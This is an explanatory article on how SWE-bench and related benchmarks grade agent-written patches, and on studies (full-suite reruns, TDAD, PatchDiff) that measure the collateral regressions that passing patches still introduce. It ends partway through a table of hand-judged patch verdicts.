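# Measuring collateral regressions in agent-written patches that pass their tests

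## How a benchmark decides that a patch works, and what it leaves unchecked

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that worked before. Human programmers often cause regressions, and so do coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and seeing the output, until it submits a change. Researchers score agents by running tests on the code they submit. Tests only sample what a program does, so a change can pass all of them and still cause a collateral regression, which means that it breaks untested behavior that worked before and that nobody meant to change.

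Benchmark tasks are nearly always set in a repository, which stores a software project's source code and its full change history. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature describes it in ordinary language in a report called an issue. A developer responds with a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add, and submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and may merge. Most projects also have a test suite. Each test is a small piece of code that calls part of the program and compares the result with an expected one, a comparison called an assertion.

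### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this routine into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They also discarded any that would not install and run properly, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the pull request. The benchmark splits the pull request into the test patch, which contains the edits to test files, and the reference patch, which contains the rest. The reference patch is the developers' own merged fix, and papers also call it the gold, golden or oracle patch.

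The benchmark classifies each task's tests by running them once without the reference patch and once with it. Fail-to-pass tests fail without the patch and pass with it, so they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check that existing behavior survives. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Grading ignores tests that fail both times and tests that pass only without the reference patch.

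An agent's patch then goes through these steps:

1. Reset the repository to its state before the fix and install it.
2. Apply the test patch, so that the developers' updated tests are in place.
3. Apply the agent's patch. If it will not apply, even after an automatic repair of its formatting, it scores zero.
4. Run the tests (only those in files that the pull request touched) and read from the log whether each one passed.
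5. Compare the log with the two lists. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test appears there as passed. A missing test counts as a failure.

The benchmark gives no partial credit and accepts any patch that passes the last step. Researchers in automated program repair call such a patch "plausible" to avoid claiming that it is correct.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) overstates what the pass-to-pass tests show when it says that an edit that passes them has not inadvertently broken unrelated sections of the codebase. The median task has a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, and 51 tests from a few files are unlikely to exercise more than a small part of it.

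The all-or-nothing rule can also reject correct patches, because some tests are flaky, meaning that their results change between runs of the same code, perhaps because they depend on timing or a network connection. If each of 51 pass-to-pass tests failed at random once in a thousand runs, a perfect patch would fail the grading about 5 percent of the time (1 − 0.999⁵¹), and anyone who counted each newly failing test as a regression would report damage the patch had not caused. The usual remedy is to rerun the tests on the reference patch and discard any that do not pass consistently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 did not run reliably on Epoch's machines.

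### The versions in use, and their scores

Most of the research on accepted patches uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. To create it, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one of them found a serious flaw. The developers rated whether the issue gave enough information to work from and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions (false rejection). They could report tests that accept wrong patches (false acceptance) only in a free-text field for other problems, and they did not rate the pass-to-pass tests. So "verified" means that a competent solver has a fair chance of passing, and the screening did not check whether the tests would catch collateral damage.

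The tasks are also small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that an experienced engineer could finish around 90 percent of them within an hour. They also report that 87 percent of the tasks are bug fixes and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. They add that a passing patch may introduce bugs the tests do not cover, in which case the reported scores are too high.

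Those scores are now close to the maximum. In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96 percent of the full benchmark. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had resolved 485 of 500 tasks, or 97.0 percent, on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, which tests every model in the same minimal setup. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models, and OpenAI explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it no longer considers the benchmark suitable for measuring frontier progress. The benchmark remains useful as a source of accepted patches. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) ran 18 models on it with GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The models resolved between 64.0 and 89.4 percent of tasks, which gave the researchers 6,728 accepted patches to analyze.

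*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is the harder successor, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 858 stay private for later checks, and 276 come from startups' private code. The reference patches average 107.4 changed lines across 4.1 files. Since larger tasks leave more room for misunderstanding, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the exact names of functions and classes. The builders ran the reference patch several times to find and remove flaky tests, and reviewers removed fail-to-pass tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Auditors have since found that some of the remaining tests reject correct patches.

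The best score in the 2025 paper was 43.6 percent on the public tasks. For November 2026, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* page lists two leaders. Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 61.5 percent among results from Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, which runs every model in an identical setup. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 89.9 percent among results from the models' own developers. The two scores differ in both model and setup, so readers can infer little about the effect of either from the gap. The SWE-bench website offers a 300-task Lite subset, 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and 480 tasks whose issues include images.

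### Three programs and one input

A patch that behaves differently from the reference patch may have broken something, left the job half done, or solved the problem another way. Comparing only the two patched programs cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing both with the original, unpatched program distinguishes most of them. Given the same input, the three programs' outputs can agree or differ in five ways.

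| Outputs on one input | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All three agree | No change here |
| Agent and reference agree, old differs | The agent made the requested change |
| Old and reference agree, agent differs | Collateral regression |
| Old and agent agree, reference differs | Incomplete fix |
| All three differ | Divergent fix |

Behavioral divergence is a broader term for any difference in behavior between the agent's patch and the reference patch on the same input, whether or not either patch is wrong. A study that reports only behavioral divergence counts regressions, incomplete fixes and divergent fixes together.

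An invented example shows how the verdicts fall. A website divides search results into pages, and this Python function computes how many pages it needs (`//` divides and rounds down):

```python
def page_count(total, size):
    return total // size + 1
```

A user files an issue: with 10 results and 10 to a page, the site shows an empty second page. The developers' fix rounds up instead, and never returns less than one page, because the site prints "no results" on page one:

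```python
    return max(1, -(-total // size))
```

Their pull request adds a fail-to-pass test that checks whether `page_count(10, 10)` equals 1. An older pass-to-pass test checks whether `page_count(25, 10)` equals 3. Agents might write any of three patches. Patch A rounds up but leaves out the minimum of one. Patches B and C keep the old formula but add a special case that returns 1, which B applies when `total` equals `size` and C applies whenever `total` is a multiple of `size`.

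| Call | Old | Reference | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `page_count(25, 10)` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `page_count(10, 10)` | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `page_count(20, 10)` | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| `page_count(0, 10)` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The benchmark would accept all three patches. Patch A is a collateral regression on the empty search, because the "no results" page worked before and is now gone. Patch B is an incomplete fix, since 20 results still produce an empty third page. Patch C is a bad divergent fix, because it makes half of the 20 results unreachable. Each verdict applies to a single input, so one patch can receive several, and a patch with no bad verdict may not have been run on an input that exposes a problem.

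*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a similar real case in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates, though neither coordinate is imaginary. The developers corrected the check. The agent CodeStory made the program skip the check whenever evaluation is off, and its patch passed. The paper's counterexample is a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the old code and the developers' reference patch both reject but the agent's patch accepts.

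The scheme assumes that the reference patch records what the developers intended, and it mislabels behavior where that assumption is false. In the example, `page_count(-5, 10)` returns 0 in the old program and in all three agent patches, but it returns 1 in the reference patch as a side effect of `max`. The table therefore classifies all three agent patches as incomplete fixes, although no one asked for a change to how negative totals are handled. A reference patch can also introduce a bug. An agent that makes the same mistake is then credited with the requested change, while an agent that avoids it is marked as leaving the fix incomplete.

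The other weak spot is an input with no single right output. Suppose the documentation doesn't specify the order of a list that a function returns, and the old program and the reference happen to return the same order. If an agent's patch returns a different order, the table counts it as a collateral regression, though perhaps no one could reasonably expect the old order. Some user's code may still depend on it. Comparing the text of the patches instead of their behavior would be worse. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a sample of 177 correct patches, 45 of which differed in wording from the developers' version. The paper treats a difference in behavior as a reason to inspect further, and as strong evidence only when the input is legitimate and the expected output follows from the requirement.

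### Why a regression can pass

The simplest reason is that no test covers the behavior. Nothing in the example calls `page_count` with zero results, so Patch A goes through.

As Wu and colleagues point out, a test can also execute a changed statement without checking the behavior that the change affects. If the suite called `page_count(0, 10)` but checked only that the answer was a whole number, Patch A would still pass. Coverage figures don't reveal this problem, because they record only which lines ran.

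Sometimes a good test exists but the benchmark does not run it. A test that searches for nonsense on the search page and checks for the words "no results" would catch Patch A. It would probably be in the test file for the search page, which a pull request about `page_count` might not touch. Dropping flaky tests also leaves whatever they covered unchecked.

Finally, the harm may not be functional. An agent could count pages by loading every result into memory, which would give the right number every time but make the site run slowly or crash under load. Tests that compare only outputs will not detect slower code, a security hole or code that the next developer cannot follow. The three-program comparison will not detect them either, unless someone measures running time or memory as part of the output.

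### What program repair had already found

Researchers found this problem long before language models wrote patches. Early repair tools such as GenProg generated many variants of a faulty program, ran the tests on each, and kept a variant that passed. In 2015 Qi and colleagues reran archived patches from such tools. By Wu and colleagues' account, some patches did not produce the outcomes the tests were meant to require, because the test scripts checked only weak signs of success. In the setup for the programming language PHP, the patched interpreter was itself used in evaluating the tests. Other patches did pass the tests but still violated the program's intended functionality.

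Earlier evaluations had used the same tests to guide repair tools and to judge their patches. Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, gave the tools one set of tests and judged the results on another, written independently. Patches that passed the first set could fail the second, a problem researchers call overfitting. Stronger tests during the repair led to better results on the independent set, at least for the small programs in the study. Minimizing a patch did not remove the problem, and patches by novice human programmers overfitted too. Long and Rinard later found that, among the candidates available to two repair tools, incorrect patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, so a tool that stops at the first passing candidate will usually stop at a wrong one.

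Coding agents do not see the tests used to grade their patches. Epoch AI also runs its agents without network access, deletes the part of the repository's history that contains the human fix, and tells the model not to modify the tests. Under these conditions, an agent cannot overfit directly by trying variants until the fail-to-pass tests pass.

Hiding the tests does not fill the gaps in them, however. Agents can still run the tests already in the repository, and a careful agent will fix any failures before it submits. The regressions that remain in accepted patches are therefore probably mostly in behavior that the existing tests do not cover, which is also where they are hardest to measure. Agents also write their own tests. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5 percent of accepted patches edit a test file, though the grading restores the developers' versions and so ignores those edits.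 The agents' tests are of limited help, because a model that has misread the issue may write a test that repeats the mistake.

Regression rates on SWE-bench Verified may be lower than on code the model hasn't trained on, because an agent that reproduces a fix from its training data also reproduces the developers' precautions against side effects. Half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on these codebases and their later changes.

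## Existing tests as the measure: which are run, and how failures are counted

The easiest way to look for a regression is to run existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so most of a project's suite can still be used to recheck the patches that passed.

### Running the whole suite on accepted patches

Wang and colleagues took that second look. They gathered every accepted patch on SWE-bench Verified from three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. That made 877 patches, at most one per agent and task. They put each patch through these steps:

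1. Apply the developers' test patch to the old repository and collect every test file in it.
2. Run all of those files with the agent's patch and, separately, with the reference patch.
3. Note each test that passes with the reference patch and fails with the agent's.
4. Run the noted tests 20 times with the reference patch and discard the flaky ones.
5. Set aside any patch that fails only tests of coding style, such as a check for trailing whitespace.

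They counted a patch as incorrect if at least one failing test remained.

| Agent | Accepted patches | Failed the full suite | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | | |

The scores fall by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, and the ranking of the agents stays the same. These agents resolved far fewer tasks than the current leaders, so the rate may not hold for newer agents.

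One of the 68 is CodeStory's patch for django-13279. The task was to make Django write session data in its older format whenever a site selects SHA-1, the older hashing algorithm. The patch passed the tests in the files that the pull request had changed, but failed a developer test of `_legacy_decode`, the function that reads the older format. This suggests that the function could not read the data the patch wrote.

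Wang and colleagues describe all 68 patches as introducing regressions, but they do not compare the test results with those of the old program. If a test also failed before the fix, its failure under the agent's patch suggests an incomplete or divergent fix rather than a regression. The Django case may be an example, since the old code did not write the older format under that setting. Such tests should be uncommon outside the files the pull request changed, because developers usually put the tests for a fix in the same pull request, so most of the 68 are probably collateral regressions.

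Flaky tests leave more doubt, because the 20 reruns used only the reference patch. A test that fails at random once in a hundred runs passes 20 times in a row 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰), so the filter would usually keep it. If a project had ten such tests, about 8 percent of correct patches would fail one by chance and still count as failures after the filter, which is roughly the rate the study measured. Nobody knows how many such tests these projects have, and reruns with the agent's patch would have removed the doubt. The first author later inspected a sample of patches by hand and found that all 11 that had failed the full suite were incorrect, which gives some reassurance. However, the test failures were part of the evidence for that judgment, so it is not an independent check.

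### What a full run costs, and who pays for it

In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 11,769 tests per SWE-bench Verified task. Across the Verified and Lite subsets, running all of a task's tests took 23 minutes 49 seconds on average, and 37 and a half minutes for the machine-learning library scikit-learn. At that average pace, one pass over all 500 Verified tasks takes about 200 hours of machine time. Researchers can spread the work over many machines and reuse the results for the reference patches, but each agent they test requires a new pass.

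On average, only 528 of those 11,769 tests run any of the functions that contained the bug. That is still about ten times the 51 pass-to-pass tests in the median SWE-bench task, although comparing a mean with a median probably exaggerates the gap. A benchmark could therefore get most of the benefit of the full suite by running about a twentieth of it.

The selection would have to follow the agent's edits, since an agent may change functions that the developers left alone. *PerfAgent* (2026), which describes a system for speeding up existing code, calls running full suites on large repositories impractical and selects tests based on the edits instead. A plugin records which code each test executes, and after each edit the system runs only the affected tests. This cut the number of tests run by 66 to 99 percent on one benchmark and by 47 to 98 percent on another. The selection can still miss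 a test that depends on something other than executed code, such as a data file.

Choosing the tests before a patch exists takes less time but covers less of the relevant code. Chen and colleagues had a language model guess which functions an issue concerned, then picked a small set of tests that ran those functions. The set averaged nine tests and took 52 seconds, but it covered only 71 percent of the lines that the full set of relevant tests covered. Such a small set is better suited to giving an agent feedback while it works than to grading its patch. In one Django task, an agent's first patch broke an existing test for an empty directory. The agent saw the failure and repaired the patch, resolving a task it had previously failed.

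Benchmarks built since SWE-bench differ in how much of a project's test suite they run. Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, which both include Java projects, run the entire suite by default, according to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026). The *SWE-Bench++* (2025) pipeline accepts either all the tests or a targeted subset. The SWE-Bench Pro grader runs a task-specific script, then checks only the tests on the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists. Deng and colleagues, who built the benchmark, do not state how much of each project's suite those lists cover.

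Even within *SWE rebench V2*, a single set of tasks that researchers use to train agents, the pass-to-pass lists range from zero to about 327,000 tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes a task from Amaranth, a Python project, whose pass-to-pass list is empty, so grading uses only its 20 fail-to-pass tests.

### Counting broken tests and counting broken patches

A study must also decide how to count test failures. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) scored pass-to-pass failures separately, whereas SWE-bench uses them only to reject a patch. They wanted to know whether an agent causes fewer regressions if it knows which existing tests its edits might break.

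The tool, Test-Driven Agentic Development, first parses a Python repository and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. It links tests to code mainly by name, so that `test_foo.py` goes with `foo.py`, and uses the directory layout where names are ambiguous. For a given edit, it ranks tests by how closely they depend on the changed code, from those that target it directly to those that only import the changed file. The agent receives the result as a text file that maps source files to test files. It searches this file, runs the tests it finds and fixes any failures before submitting.

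The main experiment used the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight model small enough to run on consumer hardware in compressed form. The model had up to 15 minutes per task. Alonso and colleagues compared three setups: a baseline prompt, a prompt that also told the agent to write tests before code, and the test-first prompt with the map added.

They calculated two regression rates. If there are N patches, and patch i breaks fᵢ of its nᵢ pass-to-pass tests, then:

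- test-level rate = (f₁ + … + f_N) / (n₁ + … + n_N), the share of all tests that broke
- instance-level rate = (number of patches with fᵢ ≥ 1) / N, the share of patches that broke at least one test

| | Baseline | Test-first prompt | Test-first prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches submitted, of 100 tasks | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
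| Test-level rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke a test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Instance-level rate | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

(The last rate should be 33.8 percent, since the map setup broke tests with 25 of 74 patches.)

The map cut test-level regressions by 70 percent compared with the baseline, while test-first instructions without the map made them much worse. The three setups hardly differ at instance level. Alonso and colleagues treat the test-level rate as primary because a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than one that breaks a single test.

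The number of broken tests is a poor measure of harm. A misspelled import in a central file can stop hundreds of tests from loading, but any developer who ran the suite would notice at once and might fix it in a minute. A wrong result in a rare case may break only one test, or none, and reach users.

### A few tasks decide the test-level result

The test-level rate also gives more weight to tasks with more tests. In the baseline, two patches to Astropy, a library for astronomers, account for 402 of the 562 failures. The patch for astropy-13977 broke all 322 of its pass-to-pass tests, and the one for astropy-8872 broke all 80. Similarly, a large share of the failures under the test-first prompt come from three Django tasks on which the patches broke every test. Leaving out these tasks changes the rates as follows.

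| Tasks left out | Baseline | Test-first prompt | Test-first prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 562/9,245 = 6.08% | 799/8,040 = 9.94% | 155/8,536 = 1.82% |
| astropy-8872 | 482/9,165 = 5.26% | 719/7,960 = 9.03% | 155/8,536 = 1.82% |
| Both astropy tasks | 160/8,843 = 1.81% | 715/7,638 = 9.36% | 143/8,214 = 1.74% |
| Both astropy tasks and three Django tasks | 156/8,491 = 1.84% | 112/7,035 = 1.59% | 143/8,214 = 1.74% |

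The map's 70 percent reduction shrinks to about 4 percent without the two astropy tasks. Without all five tasks, the test-first prompt has the lowest regression rate of the three, so the finding that it makes regressions worse also depends on a few patches.

The 80 failures on astropy-8872 are probably not regressions. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found that all eight agents it examined failed this task because the test runner could not collect its tests. The SWE-bench maintainers confirmed the bug, and *Arctic-SWE* leaves the task out of its evaluation for the same reason. SWE-bench counts a missing test as a failure, so any patch for the task appears to break all of its tests. Wang and colleagues' comparison would have revealed the problem, because the reference patch fails those tests too.

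The damage on astropy-13977 is more likely to be real. The tests can evidently run, because the patches from the other two setups broke only 4 and 12 of the same 322. Avoiding such a failure matters, so dropping the task altogether would ignore a possible benefit of the map. But the experiment has only one patch per setup and task, and the setup that broke only 4 tests had no map, so there is no reason here to credit the map rather than luck or the test-first instructions.

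Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no significance tests, and take the size of the drop as a sign that it matters in practice. The size is misleading because tests within a task tend to fail together. The baseline's 9,245 test results come from only 86 patches, so any estimate of the uncertainty should resample patches or tasks instead of individual tests. Averaging the failure rates of each patch would also help. The patch for astropy-13977 adds 3.5 percentage points to the baseline's test-level rate but would add only 1.2 to such an average.

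The instance-level rate is less prone to this distortion because each patch counts at most once, but it is more sensitive to flaky tests. The average baseline patch faced about 107 pass-to-pass tests, so even one random failure per thousand test runs would make a tenth of harmless patches look damaging. *TDAD*'s evaluation protocol includes no reruns, so some of the 26 baseline patches that broke a test may have done no damage.

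### Agents that submit nothing

Both rates leave out empty patches, where the agent submitted no change, so an agent can lower its regression rate by submitting nothing on tasks where it would have caused regressions. There were 14 empty patches in the baseline, 25 with the test-first prompt and 26 with the map. With the map, the agent submitted nothing on four of the five tasks in the exclusion table, including all three Django tasks.

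Counting every task avoids the problem. Each of the 100 tasks falls into exactly one row, because no resolved patch in the experiment had a pass-to-pass failure.

| Outcome | Baseline | Test-first prompt | Test-first prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Unresolved, broke no test | 29 | 19 | 20 |
| Unresolved, broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Nothing submitted | 14 | 25 | 26 |

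Compared with the baseline, the other two setups mostly replaced harmless failed patches with empty ones. The number of tasks on which the agent broke something barely changed.

Alonso and colleagues suggest that agents with the map refrained from submitting patches when it showed a high risk of regression. But the test-first prompt without the map led to almost as many empty patches, so the longer instructions may be the cause. The number of submitted patches should also have fallen in a second experiment if the map's main effect were to make agents cautious. Instead, with a different model and agent on 25 tasks, the map raised the number from 10 to 17, and no patch from either setup broke a pass-to-pass test.

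### Why the measured damage lies outside accepted patches

Alonso and colleagues found no patch that resolved its issue and also broke a pass-to-pass test, and they conclude that correct fixes and regressions are largely separate for this model. This is an empirical finding only if they applied their stated definition of "resolved", which requires only the fail-to-pass tests to pass. They graded the patches with SWE-bench's own software, which calls a task resolved only if every pass-to-pass test passes as well. If they used its verdict, no resolved patch could have broken a pass-to-pass test.

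On that reading, every regression in *TDAD* comes from a patch that the benchmark rejected. In the baseline, 26 of the 55 submitted patches that failed to resolve their issue also caused a regression. This is useful if someone might merge an agent's failed patches anyway, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the damage in accepted patches.

Wang and colleagues do find such damage, because they run tests that were not used to accept the patches. Once a benchmark uses those tests to accept patches, they can no longer reveal regressions in the accepted ones. If SWE-bench ran the full suite, it would reject the 68 failing patches, and the remaining 809 would have no known regressions by definition.

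The limit matters more as agents improve. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the harder benchmark, reports that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1 percent of its tasks, so nearly all of their patches pass every test it runs. It advises maintainers to repair unclear instructions and keep the tests fixed, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Keeping the tests fixed does not extend them to behavior they never covered. To check that behavior, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which generates new tests that give different results for an agent's patch and the reference patch.

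## PatchDiff: generating tests on which two patches disagree

Wang and colleagues call a test differentiating if it passes under one patch and fails under the other. If the reference patch is right, a wrong patch must behave differently from it on some input. But two correct patches can also behave differently, so a person still has to judge each difference PatchDiff finds.

DiffTGen, a 2017 tool from program-repair research, had already applied this idea to Java bugs. It generated inputs on which a repair tool's patch and the reference patch gave different outputs. Wu and colleagues report that it found tests that revealed faults in 39 of 79 suspect patches. PatchDiff applies the idea to large Python projects, where even setting up a valid call to the changed code can be difficult.

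### How the search works

PatchDiff puts each accepted patch through these steps:

1. Compare the text of the two patches without their comments, and stop if they are identical.
2. Make two copies of the repository, both with the developers' test patch, and apply the agent's patch to one and the reference patch to the other. Run every test file in both copies and record the chain of calls from each test to any function that a patch changed.
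3. In each chain, pick the first function outside the test files as a target. The developers' tests call the targets directly, so the developers probably had definite expectations of them.
4. Keep at most ten targets, preferring those whose shortest chain contains the fewest functions outside the test files.
5. For each target, collect the files from the unpatched repository that contain the target, a changed function or any other function in the chains. Delete all other functions from these files, and mark each line where a developers' test calls the target.
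6. Send a language model the target, both patches, the collected code and the shortest chain from each copy. Instruct it to work out how the patches affect the target and then write a test file that passes under one patch and fails under the other. Request ten files per target.
7. If a file does not separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, send it back with the results from the reference copy and request a version that passes there. Do this for up to two rounds.
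8. Discard any test that enters the project's code through a function other than a target.
9. Run the remaining tests 20 times under each patch. Keep a test if it passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

The model was GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from July 2024. It wrote up to 100 test files per patch before any repairs, ten for each of ten targets.

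Repair rounds can turn a test with a wrong expected value into one that differentiates the patches. In the `page_count` example, the reference returns 1 on an empty search and Patch A returns 0. If the model writes a test that requires 2, the test fails under both patches. Once the model replaces the 2 with the reference's output, the test passes under the reference and fails under Patch A. A test that required 0 would also count as differentiating, even though it would pass under the faulty patch and fail under the correct one. PatchDiff therefore establishes that two patches differ, but a test's expected value is not evidence of which patch is right.

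The choice of targets also limits PatchDiff to finding untested inputs to functions that developers' tests already reach. If no test reaches a changed function, no chain leads to it, so PatchDiff doesn't test it and misses any damage there.

The last filter is rather lenient. A test that fails at random in 3.4 percent of runs, whichever patch is in place, has an even chance of passing 20 times under one patch and failing at least once under the other. Such tests must first separate the patches by luck, so only about 3 percent would survive both steps. Still, requiring 20 failures under the second patch would have removed nearly all of them.

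### A point with an imaginary coordinate

CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714, the SymPy issue described earlier, contains a regression that PatchDiff exposed. This code from the issue wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates:

```python
with sp.evaluate(False):
    sp.S('Point2D(Integer(1),Integer(2))')
```

The first line switches off SymPy's automatic evaluation, and the second creates the point (1, 2) from text. The fault was in the condition that triggers the error. For each numeric coordinate `a`, the old program and the reference patch check the following:

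```python
im(a)                   # old
im(a).is_zero is False  # reference
```

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. Normally `im(1)` evaluates to 0, which Python treats as false. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(1)` as an expression, which Python treats as true, so the old code rejected every numeric point. The reference patch tests whether SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory's patch keeps the faulty condition but puts `if evaluate:` before it, so the program skips the check when evaluation is off.

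PatchDiff's test tries to create `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit, and expects an error. It passes under the reference patch and fails under CodeStory's. In the three-program scheme, the two inputs get different verdicts:

| Input | Old | Reference | CodeStory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), evaluation off everywhere | Error | Point | Point | Requested change |
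| (I, 1), `evaluate=False` for this point | Error | Error | Point | Collateral regression |

The old program rejected everything when evaluation was off everywhere, as in the issue. But the test uses a keyword to turn evaluation off for a single point, and in that setting the old check still accepted real coordinates and rejected imaginary ones. According to SymPy's *Points* page, this keyword controls whether decimal numbers become exact types. A user who sets it to keep decimals as they are would lose the protection against imaginary coordinates without warning.

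Other researchers read the requirement the same way. *Agent KB* (2025), which describes a system that gives agents lessons from earlier tasks, includes advice for this bug. It warns against skipping the check for coordinates that really are imaginary, and labels the warning "Most important".

### How many accepted patches diverge

Wang and colleagues ran PatchDiff on the same 877 accepted patches they had run through the full developer suite. It found a differentiating test for 260 of them.

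| Agent | Accepted patches | Divergent | Divergent, but passed the full suite | Score | Score without divergent patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 91 (29.3%) | 74 | 62.2% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 97 (32.2%) | 81 | 60.2% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 72 (27.2%) | 60 | 53.0% | 38.6% |
| All three | 877 | 260 (29.6%) | 215 | | |

The last column treats every difference as a mistake, so it is not a corrected score. The full suite had failed 68 patches, and PatchDiff flagged 45 of them, or about two-thirds of the patches where the developers' own tests had already revealed a difference. If it performs equally well on all divergent patches, about 390 of the 877 diverge from the reference. The true number may be higher, since differences that break an existing test are probably among the easier ones to find.

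Wang and colleagues also tried two general test generators: Pynguin, which generates Python tests by automated search, and CoverUp, which has a language model write tests that cover more of the code. Both need Python 3.10 or later, as do only 14.8 percent of the benchmark's tasks, which left 133 patches for the comparison.

| Tool | Patches with any generated test | Patches with a differentiating test |
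|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 117 | 56 |
| CoverUp | 40 | 0 |
| Pynguin | 3 | 0 |

PatchDiff skipped 15 patches that were identical to the reference and one that it could not parse. The other tools' zeros mostly reflect how hard they are to run on these projects. Pynguin stopped on 93 patches with an error that may be a bug in its code, and CoverUp often failed to set up what a project needed, such as Django's database. CoverUp's zero out of 40 is more informative, because CoverUp used the same model as PatchDiff. But it worked only from the repository with the reference patch applied, so nothing steered it toward inputs on which the agent's patch behaves differently.

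PatchDiff found differences in 42 percent of these 133 patches, compared with 27 percent of the other 744, so a study's divergence rate depends heavily on which tasks it includes.

### What causes the differences

To find out where the differences came from, Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 divergent patches by hand. They broke each patch into changes to particular behaviors and matched the changes that the agent and the developers had both made. Then they identified the change responsible for the test result.

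| Cause of the difference | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both change the same behavior, but differently | 36 (46.8%) | sympy-23262: when to add a comma to a tuple |
| The agent makes an extra change | 21 (27.3%) | sympy-14711: the agent changes how a check on vectors handles 0 |
| The patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) | django-12858: the agent changes a class, the developers change when Django reports an error |
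| The agent leaves out a change | 4 (5.2%) | matplotlib-22719: both change `convert`, only the developers change `update` |

Of the 21 extra changes, 13 handle additional situations, such as a special input or a safety check, and 8 change another part of the program's logic.

The tuple case shows that the developers' patch can be the faulty one. SymPy can turn formulas into Python code, and Python requires a comma after a tuple's only element, as in `(1,)`. The old code left this comma out. The developers' patch adds a comma to every tuple, so it turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The old code and the patch from the agent LearnByInteract both produce the correct `()`. The three-program scheme would label the agent's patch an incomplete fix on this input, even though the developers' patch introduced the regression.

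Extra changes outnumber missing ones by five to one, and Wang and colleagues infer that the divergent patches tend to add changes rather than omit necessary ones. That holds for accepted patches but may not hold for agents in general, because a patch that omits something important usually fails the fail-to-pass tests and never enters the sample. A patch with an unneeded addition fails because of it only if a pass-to-pass test exercises that addition.

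They also suggest treating extra changes as a warning sign, because such changes caused the errors in 8 of the 22 patches they judged incorrect. So 8 of the 21 patches with extra changes (38 percent) were incorrect, compared with 14 of the other 56 (25 percent). With so few patches, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Which differences are mistakes

The first author then judged whether each of the 77 patches was correct, using the issue, the code, the reference patch, and the results of the developers' tests and the generated tests. A second author helped settle ambiguous cases.

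| Verdict | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect: regression | 11 | sympy-22714: accepts imaginary coordinates |
| Incorrect: partial fix | 6 | scikit-learn-14496: a setting still fails for some fractions between 0 and 1 |
| Incorrect: irrelevant behavioral change | 3 | django-15104: repeats a line and so puts duplicates in a list |
| Incorrect: plain error | 2 | sympy-20801: refers to an exception type that it never defines |
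| Correct | 4 | |
| Undecidable | 51 | matplotlib-25311: loses the canvas after loading |

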